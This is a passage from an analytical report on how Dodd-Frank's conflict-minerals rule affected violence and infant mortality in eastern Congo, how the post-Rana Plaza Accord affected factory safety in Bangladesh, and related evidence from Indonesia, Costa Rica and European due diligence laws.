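| Loots the mine, then the farms | 200 + 0.9 × 40 = 236 | 50 + 0.9 × 40 = 86 |
| Loots the mine, then fights for gold | 200 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 300 = 267.5 | 50 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 300 = 117.5 |

Halving the price cuts tax income to a quarter because it also drives miners away. Staying goes from being the best choice before the boycott to the worst after it.

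The gold group's response depends on its chance of winning. At 75%, staying to fight is worth 352.5, compared with 336 for looting its own mine and moving on to the farms. At 65%, staying is worth only 325.5, so the group loots and leaves. The model therefore predicts more looting near both kinds of mine, and more battles near gold mines.

The model assumes that each group keeps the same number of soldiers and weapons, so it can't show a group shrinking for lack of money, which is what the campaigners hoped for. Parker and Vadheim present it as a short-run model.

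Events at Bisie fit the model. About 3,000 miners worked there before the law, and most had left by October 2010. Armed groups robbed and harassed them on the road to the nearest trading town. But this happened during President Kabila's mining ban, months before the electronics companies' boycott began, so it shows the effect of losing mining income, whatever the cause.

### Violence up to 2015

Parker and Vadheim tested the predictions with monthly records from the 70 territories of eastern Congo, districts roughly equivalent to US counties. They treated 27 territories as exposed to the law: all 22 in the three provinces under Kabila's ban, and five more on the US State Department's map of conflict mines. The other 43 were the comparison group. The published article covers 2004 to 2012. In it, they use the locations of 659 mines that IPIS mapped between 2008 and 2010, and they date the law's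 effect from July 2010, when Congress passed it. The conflict records come from ACLED, a database based on news stories and aid agencies' reports.

After the law, looting of civilians increased and battles shifted towards gold-mining territories. Satellite images support the claim that the boycott affected 3T and gold mines differently. Forest clearing, which Parker and Vadheim use as a sign of mining, slowed around 3T mines in the exposed territories but not around gold mines.

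The 2014 draft covers a shorter period, 2008 to 2011, which leaves out the M23 rebellion. Fighting in that rebellion may inflate estimates of the law's effect that include 2012. In the exposed territories, incidents of violence against civilians rose by an estimated 0.58 per territory per month, a 263% increase over the pre-law average of 0.22. Battles did not rise significantly overall, but they did in territories with gold mines.

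An armed group might take years to run out of fighters and weapons, so data ending in 2012 could have missed a later fall in violence. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) extended the data to 2015. It kept the same 27 exposed territories and start date but used a fuller IPIS map of 2,282 mines. The additional mines had existed since before 2004, but surveyors hadn't visited them earlier because they were hard to reach or dangerous.

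Stoop and colleagues made these changes one at a time, so readers can see what each did to the estimates. The figures are increases in the monthly chance of at least one event in an exposed territory:

| Type of event | 659 mines, to 2012 | 2,282 mines, to 2012 | 2,282 mines, to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looting | 127% | 89% | not significant |
| Battles | 34% | 42% | 46% (weak evidence) |
| Violence against civilians | 62% | 52% | not significant |
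| Riots | 250% | 200% | 233% (weak evidence) |

Some of these percentages are large because the events were rare. For example, the monthly chance of looting rose 127%, from 3.7% to 8.4%. The bandit model doesn't predict the riots, but Stoop and colleagues had expected that people who lost their livelihoods might protest, and that tensions between artisanal miners and industrial mining companies would get worse.

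By 2015 the clearest increases were in gold areas. The best-known results are that in a territory with the average number of gold mines, battles rose by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%. These percentages measure how much more violence rose there than in a similar territory with no gold mines. For battles, an exposed territory had a 12.7% chance of one in any month before the law, and afterwards every ten gold mines added 1.2 percentage points. The average exposed territory had 46.8 gold mines, which adds 5.6 points, or 44% of 12.7. The total change in a typical territory is in the last column of the table and is much less certain.

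The results for 3T areas are less bleak. Violence did not rise with the number of 3T mines, and looting fell by half a percentage point for every ten mines, though the evidence for this is weak. Stoop and colleagues warn that many miners had moved to gold, so the people who stayed may have faced as much looting as before.

In *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (2023), Bloem widened the study area to all the countries the rule covers. Bloem also found that violence rose after the law, according to *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026). Like the two earlier studies, Bloem's covers only the period before 2016.

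### Violence after companies began to report

*The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (2024), by Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, uses data from 2010 to 2019 and dates the law's effect from 2014, when companies filed their first reports, instead of 2010. Rockmore and colleagues report the paper's result as a fall in violence in territories with 3T mines and a rise in territories with gold mines. If the fall is real, it is the most encouraging finding in this literature.

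Rockmore and colleagues extended the data to the end of 2022 and returned to the July 2010 start date. They used about 2,800 mapped mines to compare more and less exposed territories in eastern Congo. In exposed territories with an average number of gold mines, violent events became 69% more likely in a given month and battles 102% more likely. Like Stoop and colleagues' percentages, these measure the association between gold mines and violence. They found no significant effect for 3T mines in their main model.

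The increase in violence was concentrated in the territories with the most gold mines. Rockmore and colleagues sorted territories by their number of gold mines and found that the chance of a violent event rose by 30.8 percentage points in the top quarter. In the other three quarters, the estimates were between 1 and 5 points, and none was statistically significant.

For 3T mines, the same exercise gives different results from the main model. The estimates are a fall of 17.6 points in territories with the fewest 3T mines and a fall of 14.0 points in those with the most, and both are significant. The article's text describes them as increases, but the signs in its table are negative. If the table is right, Rockmore and colleagues have some evidence for the fall that Baik and colleagues reported near 3T mines.

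GAO had already concluded in 2024 that the rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo, and that violence had spread around gold mines. Rockmore and colleagues all list the US federal government as their employer, and their analysis looks closely related to GAO's, so the two should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

### What certification changed

Most of these studies treat the law as a single event affecting whole territories. In *Can Audits Shift the Battleground?*, Chang and Christensen (2024) instead studied what happened around individual gold mines when inspectors came to certify them as conflict-free. They compared each certified mine with uncertified mines in the same territory, starting from the first inspection.

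Over the next three years, the probability of conflict within 10 kilometres of a certified mine fell by an average of 8.4 percentage points, or 31%, which implies a drop from about 27% to about 19%. The probability rose further away, by 1.9 points between 25 and 50 kilometres from the mine and by 5.1 points between 50 and 75. Conflict within the 75-kilometre radius hardly changed overall. Territories with more certified mines weren't more peaceful either.

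Chang and Christensen think armed groups were responding to the inspections. Officials inspect only about 2% of known mines for the first time each year, but they return annually to mines they have already inspected. A certified mine can export legally and at a better price, so an armed group that secretly taxes it has good reason to prevent violence there. Inspectors look for soldiers, read records and interview local people, and they are much more likely to discover a violent raid than a tax that everybody pays without protest. The group can therefore move its fighters to the certified mine to protect it, leaving other mines exposed. This would give the certified mine a cleaner record and make the area around it safer, but it would put people living 60 kilometres away in more danger.

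A survey that Chang and Christensen cite found armed groups at 10% of certified mines and 40% of uncertified ones. This could mean that certification drives armed groups out, that armed groups learn to hide, or that inspectors certify mines that were already calmer. Chang and Christensen checked the last possibility and found that officials chose provinces partly based on past conflict, but don't seem to have chosen mines within a province or territory based on recent trends in local violence. It is also hard to see how officials could have picked mines where violence was about to fall nearby and rise 60 kilometres away. Armed groups also started fewer fights near certified mines, while riots and protests hardly changed, which suggests that the armed groups changed their behaviour.

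Chang and Christensen also re-examined the law's passage in 2010 and found no significant change in conflict in gold-mining areas. They identified those areas in two ways, by counting mines and by measuring how suitable the local geology was for gold. They suggest that lower prices made mines less worth protecting while the chance of a future inspection made peace more valuable, and that these two effects cancelled out.

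### Why the studies disagree

The choice of start date may explain much of the disagreement over 3T mines. Buyers had left by April 2011, so a study that compares the years before and after 2014 compares the end of the boycott with its aftermath. Suppose the monthly chance of conflict near a 3T mine was 10% before the law, 15% during the boycott and 12% after 2014. A study with data from 2010 onward and a 2014 start date would correctly measure a fall of about 3 points, while a study with a 2010 start date would correctly measure a rise.

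Rockmore and colleagues make a similar criticism of Baik and colleagues, whose data contain almost no months from before the law. They add that violence in exposed territories rose above the level elsewhere soon after July 2010, with no visible jump in 2014. But the 2014 date is reasonable for studying the effect of company reporting after the initial shock. The fall near 3T mines may partly reflect the end of the damage done by the boycott.

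Researchers also used different maps of the mines. Surveyors reached the safer and more accessible mines first, and a boycott probably had the most effect at these mines. With 2,282 mines instead of 659, Stoop and colleagues estimated a smaller increase in looting and a larger increase in battles. Violence could also have influenced which mines opened or which ones surveyors could visit. Rockmore and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only mines that surveyors had visited before 2011, and got the same result for gold. Geological data avoid this problem better, because fighting can't change where the gold is. Chang and Christensen used geological data and did not find an effect, so their study is the most serious challenge to the gold result.

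Better reporting could make violence appear to rise even if it hasn't. The Kivu Security Tracker, a monitoring project that began in 2017, was the only source for 6% of the violent events ACLED recorded in eastern Congo that year and 38% in 2018. A difference-in-differences estimate can account for reporting that improves everywhere, but North and South Kivu are both exposed provinces, so better reporting there would look like an effect of the law.

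This problem is worse for studies that count violent events than for those that record only whether a month had any violence. In Rockmore and colleagues' main count, the law is associated with 2.5 times as many violent events in exposed territories, before allowing for any extra effect of gold or 3T mines. Without the events that only the tracker reported, the ratio is just under 2. With data ending in 2016, it is 1.4 and no longer statistically significant. Their preferred estimates use the yes-or-no measure, and the gold result is about the same with or without the tracker.

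Armed groups that move between territories can also bias the comparison. If they leave an exposed territory and start fighting in a comparison territory, the difference shrinks and the study understates the law's effect. Parker and Vadheim make this point, as do Rockmore and colleagues. If a group instead leaves a comparison territory to fight over gold in an exposed one, the study overstates the effect. The displacement that Chang and Christensen found reaches 75 kilometres, far enough to cross a territory's border in many places.

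The hardest problem is separating the law's effect from that of Kabila's mining ban, which covered 22 of the 27 exposed territories and began seven weeks after Congress passed the law. Parker and Vadheim, like Seay, blame the law for the ban, so they study the two together. That is fair for studying what happened after Congress acted, but it means we can't tell from these studies how a due diligence mandate affects violence when the local government doesn't also close the mines. The six-month ban is a poor explanation for violence years later, unless the soldiers who took over mines during the ban stayed after it ended.

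Violence in eastern Congo rose from 2017 to 2021. Experts told Rockmore and colleagues that this was partly because one armed group, CODECO, emerged and another, the ADF, grew stronger. If those groups fought mostly in exposed gold areas, estimates from data running to 2022 would include some of their violence in the law's effect. This can't fully explain the gold result, which is also significant in data that end in 2016.

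### Infant deaths

The boycott could also harm people without causing violence. *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) uses a 2013–14 health survey in which women reported when each of their children was born and whether any had died. The study covers 7,697 infants born between 2007 and 2012 in 201 villages. Of these villages, 23 were in the area the law targeted and within 20 kilometres of a 3T mine. The comparison villages were either near 3T mines outside that area, or inside it but further from a 3T mine. This study also dates the law's effect from July 2010.

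Before the law, 60 of every 1,000 infants in the 23 villages died before their first birthday. Parker and colleagues estimate that the law added 86 deaths per 1,000, an increase of 143%. They added this estimate to the baseline to get a total of 146 per 1,000, so the total is not a count of deaths in those villages.

The estimate of 86 is the difference between two comparisons. Inside the targeted area, infant deaths rose by 26 per 1,000 in villages near 3T mines, relative to villages further away. Outside it, they fell by 60 per 1,000 in villages near 3T mines, relative to villages without such mines. About 70% of the headline effect (60 of the 86) is therefore an improvement that the 23 villages are presumed to have missed.

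Parker and colleagues have a plausible reason for expecting that improvement. World tin prices were rising, and infant deaths near 3T mines outside the targeted area tended to fall when the price rose. But the 23 villages started at 60 deaths per 1,000. Leaving aside changes that affected the whole region, a fall of 60 would have left them with no infant deaths, which isn't credible. The villages outside the area started with a higher death rate, so they had more room to improve. The narrower comparison, a rise of 26 per 1,000 or 43%, is a more cautious estimate, though it is too low if infant deaths would otherwise have fallen as tin prices rose.

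The number of deaths behind the estimate is also small. If births were spread evenly across villages and years, the 23 villages had roughly 370 births after July 2010. At the old rate, about 22 of those infants would have died. The main estimate implies about 32 additional deaths, and the narrower one about 10. When Parker and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the same events may affect infant deaths across a territory, four of their six main estimates remained statistically significant. The estimate of 86 in their first model did not, with a *p*-value of 0.14.

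Other patterns make it more likely that the boycott caused deaths. The estimated effect is largest close to 3T mines and shrinks with distance. It also appears in comparisons of children born to the same mother before and after the law, so a change in which families lived near the mines is unlikely to explain it. Infant deaths did not rise near gold mines, where the boycott had little effect on mining. In the studies of violence, by contrast, the gold areas did worst.

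The contrast suggests that fighting didn't cause the extra infant deaths. When Parker and colleagues accounted for armed conflict near each village, their estimate barely changed. They calculate that to offset 86 extra deaths per 1,000, the law would have had to prevent 116 conflict events near a village during an infant's first year. Only 29 of the 7,697 infants lived near that many.

The researchers think that mothers lost access to health care. The share of mothers in eastern Congo who slept under a bed net, which protects against malaria, rose from 19% in 2007 to 58% in 2013. But in villages near the boycotted mines, bed-net use in 2013 was about 18 percentage points lower than expected based on the comparison villages. Fewer women there had prenatal care than expected, too. Grow's *Field Notes* (2017), from a University of Wisconsin magazine, gives Parker's explanation that either clinics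 and services became harder to reach or families no longer had the income to pay for care. The evidence on access to care is weaker than the evidence on deaths because the two surveys visited different villages, and mothers who were keen to get health care may have moved away.

Deaths also rose near 3T mines that had no armed group. Before the law, armed groups or the army were present at only 34% of the 213 3T mines that IPIS had mapped in the targeted area. The buyers who left did not distinguish between peaceful mines and the rest, so families near peaceful mines lost their income too. In 2014 the Enough Project, quoted by Parker and colleagues, claimed as a success that armed groups and the army were "no longer present" at 67% of the 3T mines surveyed. IPIS's figures cast doubt on that claim, because about 66% of the mines it mapped had been free of them before the law, although the two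 surveys may not have covered the same mines.

The 143% figure also appears in accounts of Parker and Vadheim's work on violence, which has caused some confusion. For infant deaths, it is 86 divided by 60, and the abstract of the journal version, *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016), gives the increase as "at least 143 percent". For violence, Stoop and colleagues quote the finding in Parker and Vadheim's published article that the law increased the probability of looting by "at least 143%". The two results come from different data, and the match seems to be a coincidence.

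Other sources give different figures. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much business regulation, gives 143% for violence and 291% for looting in its blog post *Dodd-Frank's Conflict-Minerals Rule Increases Violence in the Congo*. The University of Wisconsin magazine says infant mortality "nearly doubled", although a 143% rise would be well over double. Anyone who quotes 143% should say whether it refers to looting or infant deaths, and that it describes the boycott years up to 2012.

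### How firm the findings are

The firmest finding is that the law did not reduce violence overall. Researchers have used different start dates, maps and methods, and none has found a general fall. They found falls only near 3T mines or within 10 kilometres of a certified gold mine, and violence rose elsewhere.

The evidence that violence shifted towards gold is fairly strong. Parker and Vadheim, Stoop and colleagues, Baik and colleagues, and Rockmore and colleagues all report it. The shift is also plausible because gold is the one conflict mineral that a boycott can hardly affect. But these studies mostly rely on the same conflict database, the same surveyors' maps and similar lists of exposed territories, so an error in any of these sources could affect all four studies. Chang and Christensen found no clear effect, which is also a reason for some doubt.

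The size of the harm is much less certain. Within Stoop and colleagues' paper alone, estimates of the change in looting range from no significant increase to a 127% increase, depending on the mines and years included. For infant deaths, the same data give an increase of 43% or 143%, depending on the comparison. Some infants probably died because the boycott made their families poorer, but nobody has shown how many, or whether the death rate fell again when exports recovered.

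| Study | Data | Comparison | Start date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and colleagues (2016) | 7,697 infants born 2007–2012 | Villages near 3T mines in the targeted area, and other villages | July 2010 | 86 more infant deaths per 1,000, or 26 on a narrower comparison |
| Parker and Vadheim (2017) | 659 mines, 2004–2012 | 27 exposed territories and 43 others | July 2010 | More looting; battles shifted towards gold |
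| Stoop and colleagues (2018) | 2,282 mines, 2004–2015 | The same territories | July 2010 | With average gold mines: battles up 44%, looting 51%, violence against civilians 28% |
| Bloem (2023) | All countries under the rule, before 2016 | Before and after the law | July 2010 | More violence |
| Baik and colleagues (2024) | 2010–2019 | Before and after reporting began, by type of mine | 2014 | Less violence near 3T mines, more near gold |
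| Chang and Christensen (2024), passage of the law | Gold areas, by mines and by geology | Areas with more and less gold | July 2010 | No significant change |
| Chang and Christensen (2024), certification | Gold mines, three years after first inspection | Certified and uncertified mines in the same territory | First inspection | Down 8.4 points within 10 km, up at 25–75 km, no net change |
| Rockmore and colleagues (2026) | About 2,800 mines, 2004–2022 | Exposed and less exposed territories | July 2010 | With average gold mines: violent events 69% likelier, battles 102%; no significant 3T effect in the main model |

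## Factories whose buyers stayed: Bangladesh, Indonesia and Costa Rica

Outside pressure has made workers safer or better paid in some places where buyers stayed, although the US conflict-minerals rule did not make eastern Congo safer overall. The clearest case is Bangladesh. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of clothing factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Disney had already decided to leave Bangladesh, but within about two years some 220 clothing companies had signed a contract to get their suppliers' factories repaired.

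### Disney's departure

Disney's decision to leave Bangladesh became public a week after the Rana Plaza collapse, but Disney had told its licensees and vendors seven weeks before the collapse. Its letter of 4 March 2013 gave them until the end of March 2014 to stop production in the country. A fire at the Tazreen factory in November 2012, which killed 112 people, had hastened the decision, according to The New York Times' *Some Retailers Rethink Role in Bangladesh* (2013). Labour groups said they had found Disney clothing inside the factory, but Disney denied that any of its licensees had worked there.

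No law required Disney to leave. Disney's *Permitted Sourcing Countries Policy* (2013) explains that the company mostly licenses its characters to other firms, so it has to rely on them to monitor conditions. It wanted to concentrate on countries where conditions were more likely to improve. It removed 44 countries from its list, based mainly on the World Bank's governance scores, although its goods were possibly being made in only five of them. It judged the reduced risk to be worth a possible loss of royalties.

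Disney had little to lose by leaving Bangladesh, and little leverage there, because less than 1% of the factories its contractors used were in the country. The Children's Place, a US chain that bought about 15% of its goods there, said it would stay and work on safety. Both choices fit the stay-or-leave model, though two companies are weak evidence for it.

Posner, a business professor at New York University, objected that garment workers desperately wanted to keep their jobs, and said big brands should stay and act together to protect them. Adam Kanzer of Domini Social Investments, an investment firm, thought Disney was right to put its effort where it had buying power, but wanted companies with a large presence in Bangladesh to stay. Kanzer's position seems more reasonable for a buyer as small as Disney, but it depends on other companies staying to improve conditions.

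Disney came back in July 2021. Its *Permitted Sourcing Countries Policy Update* (2021) limited licensees to factories that had completed all their repairs under the Accord's successor or another safety programme, Nirapon. Disney could now pick from factories that other brands had spent years getting repaired.

### How the Accord worked

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract between clothing brands and trade unions. Its governing committee had three union seats, three company seats and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee appointed a chief safety inspector, who could not also work for a brand, a union or a factory.

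The inspector's engineers visited the factories on behalf of all the brands. Each brand paid for the programme in proportion to how much clothing it made in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. Factories that made at least 65% of a brand's Bangladeshi output had to go through full inspection and repair. Those with small or occasional orders got only a limited first inspection, unless it showed they were high-risk. The inspector then published each report with the factory's repair plan, so anyone could check whether the owner was keeping to it.

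Brands had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs by a deadline. In return they took on obligations of their own:

- They had to negotiate prices that made the repairs financially feasible. If they preferred, they could lend the factory money, invest jointly with it or pay for the work directly.
- For the first two years, they had to keep their orders from the main factories at or above the previous year's level. This applied only as long as the business was commercially viable and the factory met the brand's terms.
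- They had to require factories to go on paying workers for up to six months if a building closed for repairs. If workers lost their jobs because a factory lost its orders, the brands had to make reasonable efforts to get them hired at safe factories.

A factory that refused to cooperate got a warning, and if that failed, all the signatories stopped buying from it. The buyers still withdrew, but from one factory at a time, and only after an inspection and a chance to make repairs.

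Sharing the cost of checks as well as repairs makes a large difference in the stay-or-leave model. If five equal buyers split both costs, each pays 2 for the checks and 8 for the fix. A buyer with an exit cost of 55 never improved conditions on its own, but with shared costs it does so at any penalty between 20 and 450. The order commitment helped on the factory's side, because an owner is more likely to buy a sprinkler system if the customers will still be there next year.

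The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration and enforce the result in the courts of the brand's home country. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands over whether the brands had made their suppliers meet the deadlines and had made the repairs affordable. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the tribunal closed both cases after the parties settled. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* reports that one brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and a further $300,000 to a union fund for supply-chain workers. The repair money comes to less than $13,400 a factory. The threat of arbitration clearly had some effect, but because both cases settled, the tribunal made no final ruling on how much a brand must contribute.

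### What the factories repaired

*Binding Power* (Anner 2018) reports that the Accord's engineers found 50 factories that needed temporary evacuation because their buildings were at imminent risk of failing. The engineers also found inadequate circuit breakers, which can start fires, in 969 factories, and 82.8% of these cases were fully fixed by March 2018.

Brands carried out the threat to stop buying. By Anner's count, 96 factories had lost the right to sell to any Accord brand by 2018, and Just Style, a trade publication, reported 133 about a year later. The Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017) also counted 207 closures among 1,923 factories, but 104 of the 207 had moved to another site. Some of the other 103 may have closed for reasons unrelated to repairs. Workers at factories that closed or lost their orders are the most likely to have been made worse off by the Accord,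 and the contract promised only "reasonable efforts" to find them work.

In 2020 the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, which factory owners, brands and unions run together, took over the inspections. The brands' commitments now come from a 2023 contract, the Bangladesh Safety Agreement (International Accord, *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*). It is part of a wider International Accord that also covers Pakistan and had 300 signatory brands by September 2026. The Bangladeshi agreement runs until 31 December 2026, and in April brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal (International Accord, *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*, 2026).

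By 30 June 2026, inspectors had found 156,325 hazards in the 1,773 factories under the agreement and confirmed that 81% were fixed, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). That leaves about 30,000 without a confirmed fix. Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group, put the rate at 89% while the 2018 version of the Accord was in force. The list of hazards has since grown by about half, and the council changed how it calculates the rate in 2026, so the lower figure doesn't mean that safety has got worse.

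Factories have been much slower to finish repairs than to start them. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026) shows that only 655 of 1,881 factories had official recognition for completing every repair from their first inspection, so Disney's condition would still have ruled out about two-thirds of them. Fire alarms and sprinklers caused most of the delay. Structural repairs were also behind, although a structural failure killed the workers at Rana Plaza. Of the 1,386 factories with an approved engineering assessment, 796 had finished their structural repairs. Another 341 factories were in the council's warning process.

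These repairs are still better evidence of improvement than a clean audit, because a working fire door directly protects workers. The Business Social Compliance Initiative, a monitoring group, had approved two of the factories inside Rana Plaza without checking whether the building was sound. But the repair counts have no comparison group. The government and factory owners might have made some of the repairs anyway after a disaster on that scale, and nobody has shown how many.

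The programmes also did not cover a large part of the industry. In 2017 the Accord and a similar scheme of North American companies, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, together reached 3.2 million workers, or 63% of those in export factories, which left out about 1.9 million (NYU Stern, 2017). A later fire in the Mirpur area of Dhaka killed at least 16 people behind locked exits at a site that no Accord brand had listed as a supplier.

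The Accord was not meant to raise wages either. In November 2026 garment workers were protesting for a monthly wage of 30,000 taka, up from 12,500, and the unrest had closed 147 factories, according to The Straits Times' *Bangladesh garment-makers threaten to quit wage talks* (2026).

### A randomised trial of safety committees

One part of the buyers' work in Bangladesh has been studied with a proper comparison group. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh changed its law to require factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, tested what happened when foreign buyers enforced that requirement. The buyers were the 29 members of the Alliance, including Walmart, Gap and Target, so the study did not test the Accord.

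Boudreau randomly assigned 41 of 84 factories to the Alliance's six-month enforcement programme. The law applied to all 84, so the difference between the two groups measures what the buyers' enforcement added to the law. Factories in the programme complied better with the law, and their safety indicators improved by a small but statistically significant amount. The programme did not seem to make the factories much less efficient.

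Nearly all of the gain was in well-managed factories. In an earlier version of the paper, Boudreau (2020) reported that neither compliance nor safety improved in badly managed factories, and that workers there became less satisfied with their jobs. Buyer pressure alone may therefore do little for the workers who most need a safety committee, because they probably work for the managers least able to run one. Those factories may need help with management before enforcement does any good.

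The trial is strong evidence that buyers can get factories to obey a local law. It can't show whether workers are better off when buyers stay than when they leave, because buyers stayed in both groups.

### How importers reacted to the disaster

The Rana Plaza collapse did not cause a de facto boycott of Bangladesh, which suggests that a scandal alone is not enough to drive buyers away. In *The effects of the Rana Plaza collapse on the sourcing choices of French importers*, Pamina Koenig and Sandra Poncet (2022) used monthly company-level customs records and a difference-in-differences design. They matched the records against a list of 29 international retailers, including Zara and Mango, that campaigners and the media had linked to the building. French textile imports from Bangladesh kept rising after the collapse, and the linked retailers' total imports from all countries did not fall.

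A steady total can hide a shift in orders from one importing country to another, and there is some evidence of such a shift. An earlier study, Koenig and Poncet's *Social responsibility scandals and trade*, compared importing countries whose brands had been publicly linked to the disaster with those whose brands had not. Imports from Bangladesh were markedly disrupted in the first group, and the decline was larger where national retailers had faced more campaigns. Total imports from Bangladesh nevertheless grew throughout 2010–2016.

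Publicity probably did push some buyers away from Bangladesh, as it did in Congo, but other buyers ordered enough to keep total orders growing. Workers at a factory that supplied a shamed brand may still have lost their market, and national trade figures would not show it.

### Higher wages in Indonesia

In the 1990s activists campaigned against low pay and bad conditions at Indonesian factories, especially those making textiles, clothing and footwear. *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions and sectors before and after the campaigns began.

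The campaigns led to large increases in real wages (wages adjusted for inflation). In their earlier working paper, Harrison and Scorse report that real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants rose 50%, which they attribute to both the campaigns and a higher minimum wage.

Owners paid for part of the increase through lower profits, and they invested less. Smaller plants became more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect of the campaigns on employment. In the working paper, hiring at the surviving plants made up for the jobs lost in closures, whereas the higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment. The new jobs may have gone to other people in other towns, rather than to the workers whose plants closed. Harrison and Scorse also thought that the campaigns had probably encouraged some plants to leave Indonesia. The campaigns would therefore count as a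 partial success for outside pressure.

### Gains and losses in Costa Rica

The studies so far look mostly at factories that were under pressure. *Responsible Sourcing?* (Alfaro-Ureña, Faber and colleagues, 2022) also examines the effects on everybody else. It covers multinational companies in Costa Rica that introduced codes of conduct with minimum standards for pay, benefits and working conditions at their suppliers. Companies enforce such codes mainly through outside audits and contracts, according to the researchers' VoxEU article, *Responsible sourcing*.

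When a multinational introduced a code, salaries rose at its suppliers for workers who had started on low wages. But even though the buyers stayed, the suppliers' sales and employment fell significantly, and low-wage workers became a smaller share of their staff.

Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues fed these estimates into a model of the whole economy. About a third of low-wage workers were employed at suppliers that the codes affected, and this group gained significantly, but most low-wage workers lost. Suppliers with higher costs hire fewer people, which leaves more workers competing for jobs elsewhere and lowers wages there. The higher costs also raise prices for everyone.

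The fall in suppliers' sales and employment is estimated from company records, but the losses in the rest of the economy come from the model, so they are less certain. The finding that most low-wage workers lose also doesn't show whether they lose on average. Hypothetically, if a third gained 3% and the rest lost 1%, the average would be a gain of about 0.3%.

The other studies could miss an effect like this, because the Accord's repair counts and Boudreau's trial include only factories that buyers were pressing to improve. If that pressure led the factories to hire fewer people, the workers harmed would not appear in the data. Safety repairs may reduce hiring less than pay rises do, since many are one-off costs, but nobody has measured this for the Accord.

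### Why Bangladesh went differently from Congo

Bangladesh was hard to replace. It was the world's second-largest clothing exporter after China, with exports of more than $18 billion in 2012 and some of the lowest wages anywhere, so a big brand that left would have paid more for its clothes and struggled to find as much capacity elsewhere. But buyers at first avoided Central Africa's tantalum, which was hard to replace, as well as its tin, which was easy to replace. Being hard to replace may therefore bring buyers back eventually without stopping them from leaving.

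Buyers acted together in both Bangladesh and Congo, but their agreements differed. The electronics companies' agreement required tagged ore before most mines could get tags, and included no promise to keep buying in the meantime. In eastern Congo, the main tin buyer dropped every mine at once. In Bangladesh, the clothing brands gave each factory an inspection, a repair schedule and a conditional promise of orders, and cut off only those that refused. By May 2017 the Accord had ended business with 71 factories, under 4% of all those it had counted.

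Factories are also easier to inspect than ore. An engineer can return to a factory to check whether the owner has widened a staircase. Ore is harder to check because a smuggler can mix ore from two mines in one sack, and an armed group can tax a mine when no inspector is there. Much of the Accord's success may be due to its choice of a problem that engineers can inspect. Bullying and unpaid overtime are harder for an engineer to see, so progress on them will probably be slower.

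The role of the state is less clear. Kalpona Akter, a Bangladeshi labour organiser, complained in 2013 that government building inspectors were so ineffectual that foreign companies had to check the buildings themselves. The Accord partly took over this job because the state was failing at it. Still, Bangladesh had a government that could pass a safety-committee law for buyers to enforce. Its factories were also not controlled by armed groups, which a brand could not have removed from a mine in eastern Congo by paying for repairs.

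It's impossible to say how much each difference mattered, because there are only two cases and they differ in at least four ways. The terms of the buyers' agreement are the most useful difference for anyone designing a rule, because they are easier to copy than the others, such as Bangladesh's share of the clothing trade, which a regulator can't control.

### A contract is not a statute

Signing the Accord was voluntary, and the brands that signed were presumably those most willing to stay or with the most to lose by leaving. Their record therefore probably overstates what a law covering every buyer would achieve. When the Pakistani version came up for renewal in 2026, four brands, including Hugo Boss and LPP, indicated that they did not intend to sign, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026).

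Unlike a bare duty to check suppliers, the Accord also included promises of orders and help with the cost of repairs, both of which the unions could enforce. A statute that copied only the inspections and penalties would make it more expensive for buyers to stay without making it harder for them to leave. Boudreau's trial is the closest of these studies to a test of a statute, but the law it examined applied to factories, which could not easily move to another country as the buyers bound by a due diligence mandate can.

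A law could, however, make companies that benefit from factory repairs help pay for them. Companies that haven't signed the Accord can now buy from a factory after the Accord's brands have made it safe, without sharing the cost of the repairs. Disney would have been an obvious company to charge in 2013. But less than 1% of its contractors' factories were in Bangladesh, so it could have avoided almost any charge by leaving the country, as it did anyway, unless the law also charged companies for leaving.

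## European due diligence laws and the duty to try before leaving

France, Germany and the European Union wrote their general due diligence laws after buyers had abandoned Congo's mines, and the German and EU laws treat leaving a supplier as a last resort. Both limit when a company must leave, but do much less to limit when it may choose to. One study of what companies did next found that German firms cut ties with risky suppliers, but another found that the French law made no measurable difference to where companies bought.

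### Where the idea of a last resort comes from

Under the United Nations principles, a company that lacks leverage over a supplier and can't gain more should consider leaving. The suggested ways to gain leverage include offering the supplier training or incentives. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change.

A company that stays while the abuse continues must be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm. It must also accept any "reputational, financial or legal" consequences of staying. This makes staying risky for a buyer that is honestly trying to fix a problem but hasn't yet succeeded.

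The Ethical Trading Initiative, a British alliance of companies, trade unions and charities, defines responsible disengagement as withdrawing while identifying, preventing and mitigating the effects on the rights of people in the supply chain. This definition is broader than the laws and applies whatever the reason for leaving, so a brand that moves its orders to save money has the same responsibilities as one that leaves over forced labour.

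### France and Germany

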